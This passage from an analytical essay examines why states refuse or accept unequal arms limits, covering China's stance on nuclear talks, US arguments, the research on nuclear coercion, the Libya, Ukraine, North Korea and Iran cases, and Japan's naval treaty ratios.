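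This argument is more about influence than survival. A bomb that would never survive a Soviet first strike might still earn Britain a place in arms talks. Britain did take part in the talks that produced the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, though it is hard to say how much its weapons helped it get there. The argument also gives states a reason not to disarm alone, but little reason to reject a ceiling that others accept too.

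French strategists called their doctrine deterrence of the strong by the weak (*dissuasion du faible au fort*). The air force general Pierre Marie Gallois argued that an attacker weighs its losses against its gains, and that conquering France would be worth less to the Soviet Union than its own largest cities. France therefore did not need to match the Soviet arsenal, as long as it could be sure of destroying those cities. By this reasoning, France could accept a ceiling far below the Soviet one, but not one too low to guarantee that damage. Better Soviet defences would raise the minimum France needed, even if Moscow added no missiles.

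The French threat is most believable when France itself is about to be destroyed. But if Soviet troops had seized only a strip of West Germany, a French president who fired at Moscow would have invited the destruction of France in return. Schelling's work suggests a partial answer, which is that leaders can frighten an opponent by creating a real risk that events will get out of hand, without having to promise a suicidal attack.

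China's leaders argued from an even weaker position, because in 1963 they had no bomb. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the American, British and Soviet governments concluded that July, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. The rule was the same for everyone, but the three governments had already learned a great deal from tests in the open air, while China had yet to test anything. Chinese officials had warned Moscow beforehand that it had no right to sign away China's freedom to make nuclear weapons.

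On 31 July 1963 the Chinese government responded to the treaty by proposing complete nuclear disarmament. According to the summary in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, all countries would stop making, testing and stockpiling nuclear weapons, destroy those they had, and dismantle their foreign military bases. The nuclear powers were unlikely to agree. The offer may have been sincere, but China had no nuclear weapons, so it would have given up much less than its rivals.

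China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) called the test ban treaty a "big fraud" that protected the monopoly of three nuclear powers, and presented the bomb as an answer to American nuclear blackmail. It complained of American submarines with nuclear missiles in the Taiwan Strait and of several dozen American underground tests since the treaty. It described coercion from the target's point of view: "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." The government argued that once the threatened side also had the bomb, blackmail would work less well and a complete ban on nuclear weapons would become more likely.

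In the same statement, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. That promise makes survival matter even more, because China could retaliate only with the weapons left after an enemy's first strike. China's leaders did not ask for equal numbers in 1964, and for decades they made do with a small force. The complete ban they predicted is no closer 62 years later, and China has since joined the NPT as one of its five recognised nuclear powers.

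### China's refusal of three-way limits

In 2020 the Trump administration wanted China to join the talks on New START, which was due to expire the following February unless Washington and Moscow extended it. Fu Cong, head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said China would join "the next day" if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level, but that everyone knew this was not going to happen. Fu put the American arsenal at about 20 times China's, TRT World reported, and called the invitation a ploy to give Washington an excuse to drop New START. Marshall Billingslea, the American negotiator, said a three-way deal offered the best chance of avoiding a three-way arms race. Washington and Moscow extended New START for five years in 2021 without China.

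Fu's offer was a debating point, but it would also have strengthened China's ability to retaliate. If the United States had cut its forces to China's level, it could no longer have aimed two warheads at every Chinese one, so more of China's force would have survived a first strike.

Chinese officials still use the same argument, though the numbers have changed. By the estimates for January 2026, the American arsenal is about eight times the size of China's. In August 2025 foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also said that the two countries' security environment and nuclear policies were "totally different", according to The Telegraph India's *China says trilateral nuclear disarmament talks with US, Russia 'unreasonable'*. If those differences are enough on their own to justify staying out of talks, China could keep refusing even after its arsenal caught up.

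In November 2025, China's State Council Information Office set out the government's position in a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). It describes China's forces as at the minimum level that national security requires and rules out an arms race with anyone. It says the countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" and should keep making "drastic and substantive reductions" that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. It also says all nuclear-weapon states should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The paper doesn't give a figure for the minimum level or for the cuts that would make conditions ripe.

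China's condition for joining arms cuts now includes no figure, so China can change what it requires. In 1982 its foreign minister, Huang Hua, told the United Nations that China would be ready to join once the two superpowers had cut their arsenals by half. Since the mid-1980s Washington and Moscow have cut theirs by more than four-fifths. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) concludes that Beijing has used its formula about special responsibilities to avoid serious talks, and finds little in the white paper to explain why China is building so much. That seems right. A state can face a real danger of a first strike and also find it convenient to set a condition that its rivals can never be sure they have met.

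New START expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, President Putin had offered to keep to its central limits informally for another year. Trump called this a "good idea", but Washington never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then said that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. On 6 February, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, urged Washington to respond positively to the Russian proposal and repeated that China would not take part in disarmament negotiations "at this stage". China was asking the two larger powers to keep limits that it would not consider for its own forces. Beijing could see this as consistent, since the larger forces are the ones that could carry out a disarming first strike, but officials in Washington saw it as free riding.

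The next refusal came in October 2026, after Trump told the broadcaster Newsmax on the 15th that the United States was talking to Russia and China about denuclearisation. A day later, Mao Ning of the Chinese foreign ministry said it was unfair, unreasonable and impossible to expect China to join disarmament talks at this stage, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应无核化* (2026).

Even so, American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* in September that they were quietly discussing China's arsenal with Beijing, along with an American allegation that China had carried out a secret nuclear test in 2020. In the week of 5 October, officials of the five recognised nuclear powers met in New York to compare their doctrines, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Fu had made the same distinction between talks and limits in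 2020, when he refused to negotiate limits but offered to discuss nuclear risks among the five. The Shenzhen declaration of 19 November is consistent with that position, since the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) never mentions the size of any country's arsenal.

Xi Jinping's statement at Shenzhen left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. The Arms Control Association notes the omission, but Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reports that China still insists on the cuts. One omission is weak evidence of a new policy, particularly five weeks after Mao's refusal. A Chinese offer to stop building if the United States cut 2,000 weapons would be a bigger change because it puts a number on the condition, but so far only Trump has described that offer in public.

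### The American case against two-party limits

The day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, argued in Geneva that the treaty had become a unilateral constraint on the United States (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). It covered almost all deployed American nuclear weapons but only a fraction of Russia's, because it left out Russia's large stock of shorter-range weapons and new systems such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile. It covered no Chinese weapons, and DiNanno said China had used the years of American and Russian restraint to expand its arsenal at a historic pace.

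Secretary of State Marco Rubio made the point about China more bluntly in an essay published at the same time, *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*. He called agreements between Washington and Moscow alone "obsolete" because the United States could soon face two nuclear peers. "Peer" overstates China's position, since it has an eighth as many warheads as the United States, and even the 1,000 it may have by 2030 would be only about a fifth of the American total. Rubio's rate of growth may also be too steep. His essay puts China's arsenal in the low 200s in 2020, whereas *What comes after New START?*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, puts it at 250 as early as 2015. Both put it at about 600 today, so the growth itself is not in doubt. The CISAC commentary also supports bringing China into the talks.

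It is less obvious why more Chinese warheads should require more American ones. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, under the treaty's own counting rules. If the United States kept to that number, lost 60% of them in a joint Russian and Chinese strike, and got 90% of the rest past the defences, it would still land 558. Those rates are invented, but it is hard to choose plausible ones that bring the total near zero, because American submarines at sea are extremely hard to find.

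The American case against a lower ceiling is much stronger if the United States needs to do more than retaliate. American planners also target the other side's nuclear forces, partly to limit damage to their own country and partly to protect allies. Japan and South Korea have to believe that an American president would risk an American city to defend them, which is easier to believe if the United States could destroy most of the enemy's missiles first. Under this policy, every new Chinese silo adds a target that needs one or two American warheads, on top of the Russian targets. DiNanno made this argument when he said that an old two-party framework could not support both the deterrent that protects Americans and the one that protects allies.

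But an American force able to destroy most of China's missiles, which reassures Tokyo, threatens Beijing because only a small share of China's arsenal would survive an attack. If China adds silos to escape that danger, American planners see more targets and want more warheads. A common ceiling would resolve this conflict only if Washington gave up some of its ability to strike Chinese forces, or if Beijing accepted continued doubt about its own ability to retaliate.

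The timing partly supports DiNanno's claim that China exploited American restraint. Satellite photographs of three new Chinese missile fields became public in 2021, not long after Washington and Moscow had extended New START. But the United States had left the INF Treaty in 2019 and had been improving its missile defences for years, so China could also have been reacting to American weapons. The claim is a stronger argument against Beijing's demand that the largest powers go first, because they had already done so, at least on long-range weapons, and China built faster.

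Some Americans who share the aim doubt that dropping the limits serves it. Liang reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told a Senate committee before the treaty expired that Russia could quickly get ahead in loading extra warheads onto its missiles. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), criticises Trump for turning down Putin's offer when no other negotiations were under way. Kimball wants all five recognised nuclear powers to freeze the size of their nuclear forces. A freeze would stop the United States and Russia from deploying their reserve warheads, but China would have to halt its build-up with no promise that the United States would stop building up its missile defences.

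### Missile defence and secrecy

China's strategists worry about missile defence at least as much as about warhead numbers. *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) reviews a decade of Chinese writing on arms control and finds that many of the writers see American proposals as a trap to lock in American superiority. Chinese strategists have long seen missile defence as the biggest threat to China's ability to retaliate, because it could intercept the few missiles that survived a first strike. They also worry that the United States could destroy Chinese launchers with accurate non-nuclear missiles. A treaty that counted only warheads would leave both dangers in place, and Hiim and Trøan think such a treaty is almost impossible to achieve.

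American missile defence plans have become more ambitious. Golden Dome, which Trump announced in 2025, is meant to include interceptors based in space. The Pentagon had awarded 18 prototype contracts for it by December 2025, according to the Arms Control Association. Nobody knows how well the system will work, and earlier defences against long-range missiles have performed worse than their builders hoped. But officials in Beijing are now choosing weapons that will be in service for decades, and they cannot safely assume that Golden Dome will fail.

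With the invented rates used earlier, China's 620 warheads would land 31 against a defence that stops half of those fired and about six against one that stops 90%. An arsenal of 1,000 would land 50 and 10. To land 31 against the better defence, China would need 3,100 warheads. If missile defence is driving the build-up, Chinese planners should be putting at least as much effort into making missiles harder to find and stop as into adding warheads. China's State Council Information Office includes survivability, missile penetration, early warning and rapid response in its list of improvements. Early warning and rapid response could let China fire before the attacking warheads landed. Nearly its whole force could then escape destruction, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

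The list fits a government worried about its ability to retaliate, but it would also fit one that wanted a stronger nuclear force to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. Neither the arithmetic nor the white paper shows which motive China has, and the two may not be separate. If China were sure it could retaliate, it would be harder to blackmail and harder to deter from using its conventional forces against a neighbour.

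The two governments disagree even more directly about transparency. DiNanno complained that China's arsenal has "no limits, no transparency, no declarations, and no controls". China replies in its white paper that openness about intentions and policies matters most at present, and that its promise not to use nuclear weapons first is the most practical form of that openness. The promise gives American planners little assurance, because no inspector can verify it and a government could quickly abandon it. But a list of launchers and their locations would greatly help anyone planning a first strike.

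China accepts some arms inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other member according to its government, and most were at civilian factories. China says it has no chemical weapons, so these visits do not expose a force that it relies on to deter attack. Nuclear secrecy does protect such a force, but American officials who cannot see how far China's nuclear build-up will go prepare for the worst. The weapons they then buy may threaten the force that the secrecy was meant to protect.

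One possible limit would avoid part of this problem. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China could voluntarily keep to New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. China might accept that because it is unlikely to exceed the limit even if it puts a missile in every launcher it has. The limit would be equal and China would give up nothing it now relies on, but Golden Dome would remain unrestricted.

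Zhao (2020), in *View From Beijing*, argued that substantive talks would require Washington to reassure China that it accepts mutual vulnerability, meaning that each country can devastate the other no matter who strikes first. Zhao proposed a joint study of whether American defences could be built to stop North Korean missiles without threatening China's. Billingslea came closer to coercion in 2020, when he said the United States knew how to spend an adversary "into oblivion". Zhao thought this only strengthened an old Chinese suspicion that the strong impose arms control on the weak, and China stayed out of the talks. An American offer to limit missile defences in return for a cap on Chinese warheads would be a better test of what Beijing wants. If China refused that too, fear of losing its ability to retaliate would be a much less convincing explanation for its refusals.

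## Does weakness in arms expose a state to coercion?

A government that refuses an arms limit lower than its rival's usually assumes that the rival would use the advantage to extract concessions. Political scientists have tested this assumption against past international crises, and their results seem to conflict. Some find that the state with more nuclear weapons tends to win, while others find that nuclear weapons do almost nothing to help a demand succeed. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that this disagreement is unsurprising because crises work in different ways, so the findings depend on which cases scholars choose and how they code them.

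### What each study counts

In *Winning with the bomb*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) studied crises between 1945 and 2000 using the International Crisis Behavior data set, which lists confrontations in which leaders saw a threat to basic values and a raised chance of fighting. They looked at each pair of opponents from both sides and counted a state as prevailing if it won concessions or its opponent dropped a demand. Nuclear-armed states were more likely to prevail against a non-nuclear opponent than against a nuclear one. Crises in which only one side had nuclear weapons were also much shorter than crises between two non-nuclear states.

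Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, asked whether a larger nuclear arsenal helps a state in a crisis when both sides have nuclear weapons. The data cover 52 pairings in 20 crises, with each pair of states counted once from each side. States with the larger arsenal were more likely to win, even after controlling for conventional strength and for which states get into nuclear crises. Kroenig's later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, reports that superior states were more than ten times as likely as inferior ones to achieve their basic goals. That ratio would fit success rates of 50% and just under 5%, so it doesn't show that superior states nearly always won. The 52 pairings also aren't independent tests, because one side's victory usually means the other's defeat.

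*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) counts threats instead of crises. Its data set has just over 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force to get it. Nuclear-armed states made 50 of these threats, and roughly a fifth worked, compared with closer to a third for other states. The gap gives no sign that nuclear weapons make threats more effective, though it is too small to show that they make threats less effective. *Standoffs* (2017), a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book on nuclear coercion, also found that a larger arsenal doesn't help against a target that has nuclear weapons of its own.

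They offer three reasons. States making demands seldom have vital interests at stake, and a threat to destroy a city over a fishing dispute, for example, is hard to believe no matter how many warheads a state has. These states can also usually carry out their threats with conventional forces. Finally, using a nuclear weapon would bring an enormous international backlash.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, object that none of these statistics test nuclear threats. They argue that nuclear weapons did not affect the outcome of most of the crises that Beardsley and Asal or Kroenig count. They looked for demands backed by an open or implied threat to use a nuclear weapon and found only ten since 1945.

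| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beardsley and Asal | 79 pairings in 36 crises with at least one nuclear state | Winning concessions or seeing a demand dropped | Nuclear states do better against non-nuclear ones |
| Kroenig | 52 pairings in 20 crises between nuclear states | Achieving basic goals in the crisis | The larger arsenal wins more often |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | Just over 200 threats, 50 of them by nuclear states | The target does what the threat demanded | Nuclear states do no better than others |
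| Downes and Glaser | 10 nuclear threats | The target changes its conduct | 3 successes |

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a nuclear-armed state demands a province from a neighbour with a larger nuclear arsenal, the neighbour refuses, and the first state drops the demand. Kroenig would count this as a win for the state with more weapons, while Sechser and Fuhrmann would count it as a failed threat by a nuclear power. The neighbour's weapons may well have helped it keep the province, but neither state used its weapons to gain territory.

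Kroenig's findings still partly conflict with Sechser and Fuhrmann's. A state considering a lower ceiling wants to know whether a rival with more warheads could force it to give in to demands. Kroenig finds that a larger arsenal helps a state do this, while Sechser and Fuhrmann find that it doesn't.

The three successes that Downes and Glaser accept are the American threat against Japan in 1945, the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969, and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. In each, the winning side had far more nuclear weapons than its target. But the gains outside Japan were modest. China returned to border talks in 1969 without giving up territory, and in 1962 the United States got the Soviet missiles out of Cuba by promising not to invade the island and quietly agreeing to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Superiority can also achieve nothing, as in October 1969, when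 President Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert, partly to make Moscow put pressure on North Vietnam, but the war continued.

Ten threats, three of them successful, are also a very small sample. If they were a random draw, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to over 60%.

### Concessions that leave no crisis behind

All of these studies include only disputes that became visible. They miss the cases in which a weak state gave way in private, which are the ones a government worried about coercion has in mind.

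An invented example shows how much this could hide. A state makes 100 demands of a much weaker rival and 100 of an equal. The weaker rival quietly accepts 60 and resists 40, while the equal quietly accepts 10 and resists 90. Both resist only the demands they care about most, and the demanding state wins half of the resulting crises. A scholar who counted only the crises would find 20 wins out of 40 against the weaker rival and 45 out of 90 against the equal, and conclude that strength made no difference. With the quiet concessions included, the demanding state gets its way 80 times against the weaker rival and 55 times against the equal.

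Fanlo and Sukin (2023) find a pattern in nuclear crises that would fit this account. The state with the larger arsenal is more likely to win when the two arsenals are similar in size, but has no advantage when its arsenal is vastly larger. They argue that a far weaker state gives in before a crisis starts, unless giving in would also threaten its existence. The weak states that enter crises are therefore the ones with the most to lose by giving in, which makes them hard to coerce. Downes and Glaser make a similar argument, but allow for an exception when a nuclear threat comes as a surprise. A state that never expected the threat had no chance to stay out of the dispute, so a lopsided nuclear balance should count against it, as it did for Japan.

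It is hard to know how often states give way before a crisis begins, because private concessions are hard to measure. In *Nuclear weapons as shields* (2009), Beardsley and Asal found that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occur. If weaker states routinely yielded to nuclear-armed ones, one might expect fewer crises between them. But nuclear states could also be making more demands, and the two effects would cancel out. Kroenig's statistical correction for selection helps only if it captures what keeps states out of crises.

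Weaker states have sometimes deferred to stronger neighbours. In 1947, for example, Finland turned down the American invitation to join the Marshall Plan, the programme of aid for rebuilding Europe, out of concern for its relations with the Soviet Union. Moscow did not need to threaten an invasion. The Soviet Union did not yet have nuclear weapons, so Finland was deferring to a much larger army next door, which a treaty on warheads would not have affected.

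### Does superiority matter once both sides can retaliate?

Jervis argued in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979) that extra weapons stop being useful once both sides have a second-strike capability. A government facing the loss of its cities takes little comfort from knowing that the enemy would lose even more. The outcome of a crisis then depends on resolve, which Kroenig defined, in a 2013 online debate with Sechser and Fuhrmann, as the willingness to run a risk of nuclear war.

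Kroenig replies that superiority affects resolve. In a crisis, both sides take steps that make nuclear war more likely without choosing it outright, and the side willing to accept more risk wins. A state that expects to suffer less in a war can accept a higher risk of one.

A simplified version of the reasoning makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose a state gains *S* if it stands firm and the rival backs down, loses *C* if war breaks out, and gets nothing if it gives way. It should stand firm as long as the risk of war is below

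S / (S + C)

If a stake is worth 10 to each side, a state that would lose 90 in a war can tolerate up to a 10% risk of war. A rival that would lose 190 can tolerate only 5%, so it should back down in a crisis that carries a 7% risk. If the two states would lose 990 and 1,090, their limits would be 1% and about 0.9%. The larger arsenal would then give almost no advantage, and a slight difference in how much each side cared about the stake would outweigh it.

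The dispute depends on how leaders see different degrees of catastrophe. Kroenig's argument holds only if they consider losing 20 cities much less bad than losing 100. Jervis thinks both losses so far exceed anything worth fighting over that the difference hardly affects the decision.

Governments have not behaved as though Jervis were right. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* describes recent research showing that states kept trying to cancel out their rivals' nuclear advantages and to threaten their rivals' forces, rather than relying on a secure deterrent. This is evidence of what officials believe, but it is weaker evidence that they are correct, since Jervis's complaint was that American planners were preparing for the wrong kind of contest. Officials may also doubt that their deterrent will stay secure, in which case Jervis's condition doesn't hold and they have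 good reason to worry.

Downes and Glaser agree with Jervis when both states have large forces that can survive an attack. Their reading of the evidence seems better, because few of Kroenig's crises involved a nuclear threat.

### Libya: disarmed, then bombed

Officials who resist disarmament most often cite countries that a stronger side attacked with conventional weapons. The question is whether nuclear weapons would have deterred those attacks.

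In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. In return, Libya's isolation ended, and the United States lifted sanctions and restored diplomatic relations. In March 2011, during an uprising, the United States, France, Britain and other countries began bombing Gaddafi's forces under a UN mandate to protect civilians. Rebels caught and killed him that October.

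Libya had no nuclear weapon to give up. It had bought centrifuge parts and a weapon design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it had not produced a useful amount of enriched uranium. A competent programme might have built a weapon in the seven years between Libya's decision to disarm and the 2011 bombing, but Libya's had made little progress in decades, and other governments could have used those years to tighten sanctions or destroy the sites. Libya did have usable chemical weapons, and it had not finished destroying its mustard agent when the bombing started, but the remaining stock did not deter the attack.

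A working nuclear weapon probably would have made Paris and London hesitate to intervene in Libya in 2011, so the case is a fair warning against relying on a stronger state's goodwill. Western governments had welcomed Gaddafi back, then helped overthrow him once an uprising changed their interests. They had not given Libya a binding guarantee, and it is hard to see what guarantee would have held, which is the commitment problem in practice. But the case doesn't establish that disarmament caused the attack. The intervention would not have happened without the uprising, and it might have come earlier if Libya had not agreed to the 2003 deal.

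### Ukraine: weapons without the codes

Ukraine looks like a stronger example because real warheads left the country. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads and a larger number of short-range weapons were on Ukrainian soil. The short-range weapons went to Russia in 1992, and the last of the strategic warheads followed in 1996. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

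Ukraine could not have fired those missiles in 1994. Moscow held the launch codes, and Soviet designers had built the missiles to reach the United States, which made them poorly suited to use against a neighbour. Ukraine had physical custody of the warheads and a capable missile industry, so its engineers could perhaps have gained control in a year or two. But it had no facilities to maintain the warheads or eventually replace them. Ukraine would also have had to do all this during an economic collapse, with both Washington and Moscow determined to stop it.

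If Ukraine had nevertheless ended up with a small working arsenal, invading in 2022 would have been far more dangerous for President Putin, so Ukrainians who regret the bargain have some reason to. But Ukraine gave up only a chance at a deterrent, and trying to acquire one might have brought on the war it was meant to prevent.

Kazakhstan, which had inherited more than 1,000 strategic warheads, received assurances similar to Ukraine's in Budapest on the same day in 1994, and Russia has not invaded it. Giving up weapons did not by itself bring an attack. The difference was that Russia wanted to control Ukraine more, and Ukraine's leaders had no way of knowing in 1994 who would govern Russia 20 years later.

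The war has tested nuclear coercion too, and so far it has supported Sechser and Fuhrmann more than Kroenig. In September 2022 Putin declared four Ukrainian provinces part of Russia, having just said that Russia would use every means to protect its territory and that this was "not a bluff". Six weeks later Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, defied the state with the world's largest nuclear arsenal and retook the city of Kherson, the capital of one of those provinces. Russia's arsenal was more useful for limiting Western involvement, since fear of escalation made Western governments slow to send some weapons and unwilling to send troops to fight. Downes and Glaser still consider the danger of nuclear compellence in Ukraine significant, and a Russian leader facing a worse defeat might have made a more specific threat.

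### North Korea: the lesson as policy

In March 2011, within days of the first bombs on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Washington had used promises of security and better relations to disarm Libya and had then attacked it. The argument came up again in 2018, when John Bolton, then the American national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for North Korean disarmament. North Korean officials reacted so angrily that President Trump briefly cancelled his summit with Kim Jong Un.

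North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, more than four years before the intervention in Libya, so Libya can't have been why it built the bomb. Libya's example gave the North Korean government a better reason to keep weapons it already had, and a convenient one to state in public.

Nobody has invaded North Korea since it acquired nuclear weapons, but nobody had invaded it in the half-century after the Korean War either. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon but chose negotiation, partly because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. North Korea could therefore already retaliate severely while it was building nuclear weapons. Libya had no comparable deterrent, and building nuclear weapons without one would be much riskier.

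North Korea's arsenal, which SIPRI estimated at about 50 warheads at the start of 2025, has been much less useful for extracting concessions than for protection. At the Hanoi summit in 2019, Kim offered to close the Yongbyon complex in exchange for relief from most of the sanctions that mattered, and got nothing. South Korea remains an American ally and still hosts American troops. A small arsenal that protects its owner but wins it little from others would fit the statistical studies fairly well.

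### Iran: close to a bomb, but without one

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, eight months after bombing its main enrichment sites. Iran had spent decades approaching a nuclear weapon but did not have one when they attacked. Of the four cases, this one seems to support most directly the claim that a state without the bomb is exposed.

The limits that Iran accepted in 2015 don't explain why it was attacked in June 2025, because by then it was closer to a weapon than it had been before it signed. Under the 2015 deal, Iran shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and took most of its centrifuges out of service. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then went well past the old limits. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

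Iran could not use its enriched uranium as a weapon without enriching it further, turning it into metal and building a device, while hostile intelligence services watched for those steps. It did have a large force of conventional missiles, and it launched hundreds at Israel during the fighting of June 2025, but Israeli and American defences stopped most of them. Israel had also badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, the year before. Iran had relied on the threat of retaliation to deter an attack, but its enemies proved willing to absorb that retaliation.

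The 2025 Israeli and American strikes on Iran are good evidence that being nearly able to build a nuclear weapon is a poor substitute for having one. Advocates of an Iranian bomb can point out that North Korea built one and Iran did not. But Iran's nuclear programme was itself a main reason that Israel and the United States gave for striking. If Iran had had no enrichment plants, they would have had less to fear and fewer targets, though the hostility between Iran and Israel had other causes. The war can't show whether Iran would have been safer developing a bomb faster or stopping its programme sooner, because moving faster might only have brought the war forward.

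### What a cautious government could infer

The evidence gives states much more reason to fear having no reliable way to retaliate than to fear being outnumbered. Beardsley and Asal's study of nuclear weapons as shields found that opponents of nuclear-armed states were more restrained in using violence. The protection is incomplete, since Egypt and Syria attacked nuclear-armed Israel in 1973 and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that one nuclear power can sometimes coerce another by threatening a limited conventional victory. Such opportunities should be rare, because the state would have to win while holding back enough to avoid nuclear escalation.

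China therefore has a strong reason to refuse a ceiling that would put the survival of its nuclear forces at risk, but only a weak reason to refuse one because of the warhead ratio. A non-nuclear state with a powerful enemy next door can put little trust in that enemy's promise of restraint unless something else would deter the enemy from breaking it. An alliance might do that, as might conventional forces strong enough to inflict heavy losses on an invader. Racing to build a bomb might too, but the state could be in the most danger during the years before the bomb is ready.

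A government can also reasonably care about a risk estimated to be small. If a permanent limit raised the chance of a successful coercive demand by one percentage point a year, the added chance of at least one over 30 years would be about 26%, compared with about 5% for a five-year limit. A cautious government that doubted its rival's intentions would therefore have more reason to accept a short agreement than a permanent one, provided it could rebuild its forces before the rival took advantage.

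## When have states refused or abandoned unequal limits?

Governments that refuse or abandon an unequal limit nearly always say that it makes them unsafe. Many also sound insulted, and some face pressures at home that they prefer not to mention. Speeches alone seldom show which motive matters most. Japan is the best case for finding out. In 1922 it accepted a treaty that limited its battle fleet to three-fifths the size of America's, and in 1934 it renounced the treaty. Historians can compare what its officials said in public with what they said in private, and even with a telegram that American codebreakers read at the time.

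### Japan's 60% navy

At a conference in Washington in November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the main naval powers stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and scrap those under construction. The United States, Britain and Japan would keep capital ships in the ratio 5:5:3. Britain had the strongest fleet but accepted equality with the United States because it feared coming third in an open race, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). Japan's delegates objected to Hughes's starting figures. By their count, Japan's existing strength was 70.5% of America's. Hughes's figures included unfinished ships, of which the United States had more.

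Japan's navy had wanted 70% of American tonnage since 1907, when its defence plan named the United States as its hypothetical enemy, as Nish notes in *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor*, a review of Sadao Asada's history of the two navies. Japanese planners expected to fight close to home, and they assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific would need about one and a half times the defender's strength to win. With a 70% ratio, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, just short of that mark, but with 60% it would be 1.67 times as strong. American planners had made much the same calculation, so Hughes held out for 60%.

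The difference in ships was small. The treaty eventually allowed the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 315,000, or 60% as much. At 70%, Japan would have had another 52,500 tons, equal to one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size.

Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, wanted a treaty because he thought Japan needed good relations with the United States and lower naval spending. On 2 December he told Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, that he believed Japan was entitled to 70% but did not want to argue the technical case. He asked how he could justify 60% to the Japanese public, who would also resent losing the *Mutsu*, a battleship that had entered service two days before. He added that reports of American fortifications in the Pacific always alarmed Japan, so a freeze on fortifications would help. In the minutes, which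 Pell quotes in *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kato talks much more about public opinion than about the balance of forces. But he was bargaining, and his requests had great military value.

Kato's position was weaker than he admitted. On 28 November Tokyo had authorised him by telegram to accept 5:5:3 if pressed. American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley translated the telegram on 2 December, the day of Kato's appeal. According to the Defense Department's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, Hughes only had to keep pressing, and Japan agreed about a week later. Japan still kept the *Mutsu*, and Hughes gave Kato the freeze on fortifications. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* explains that Hughes was sure Congress would never pay for major bases at Guam and in the Philippines anyway.

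Article XIX of the treaty froze fortifications and naval bases on American, British and Japanese islands across much of the Pacific, though the United States could still build at Hawaii and Britain at Singapore. The freeze offset much of Japan's disadvantage under the ratio, because American battleships would have to cross thousands of miles of ocean and then fight with no strong base nearby to repair them. Suppose 80% of the American tonnage could have fought in the western Pacific with a base at Guam, but only 60% without one. Japan's 315,000 tons would have faced 420,000 with the base and 315,000 without it. These percentages are invented, but The National Interest similarly concludes that accepting the ratio in return for the freeze left Japan dominant in the western Pacific.

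The Washington treaty set no limit on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, so the navies competed in building those instead. In London in 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit them too.

| Tons allowed | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
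| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

The London treaty gave Japan 69.75% of the American tonnage across four classes of ship, which was less than 1,300 tons, or roughly one destroyer, short of the 70% it wanted. The United States also agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers, which would keep Japan above 70% in that class for most of the treaty's term.

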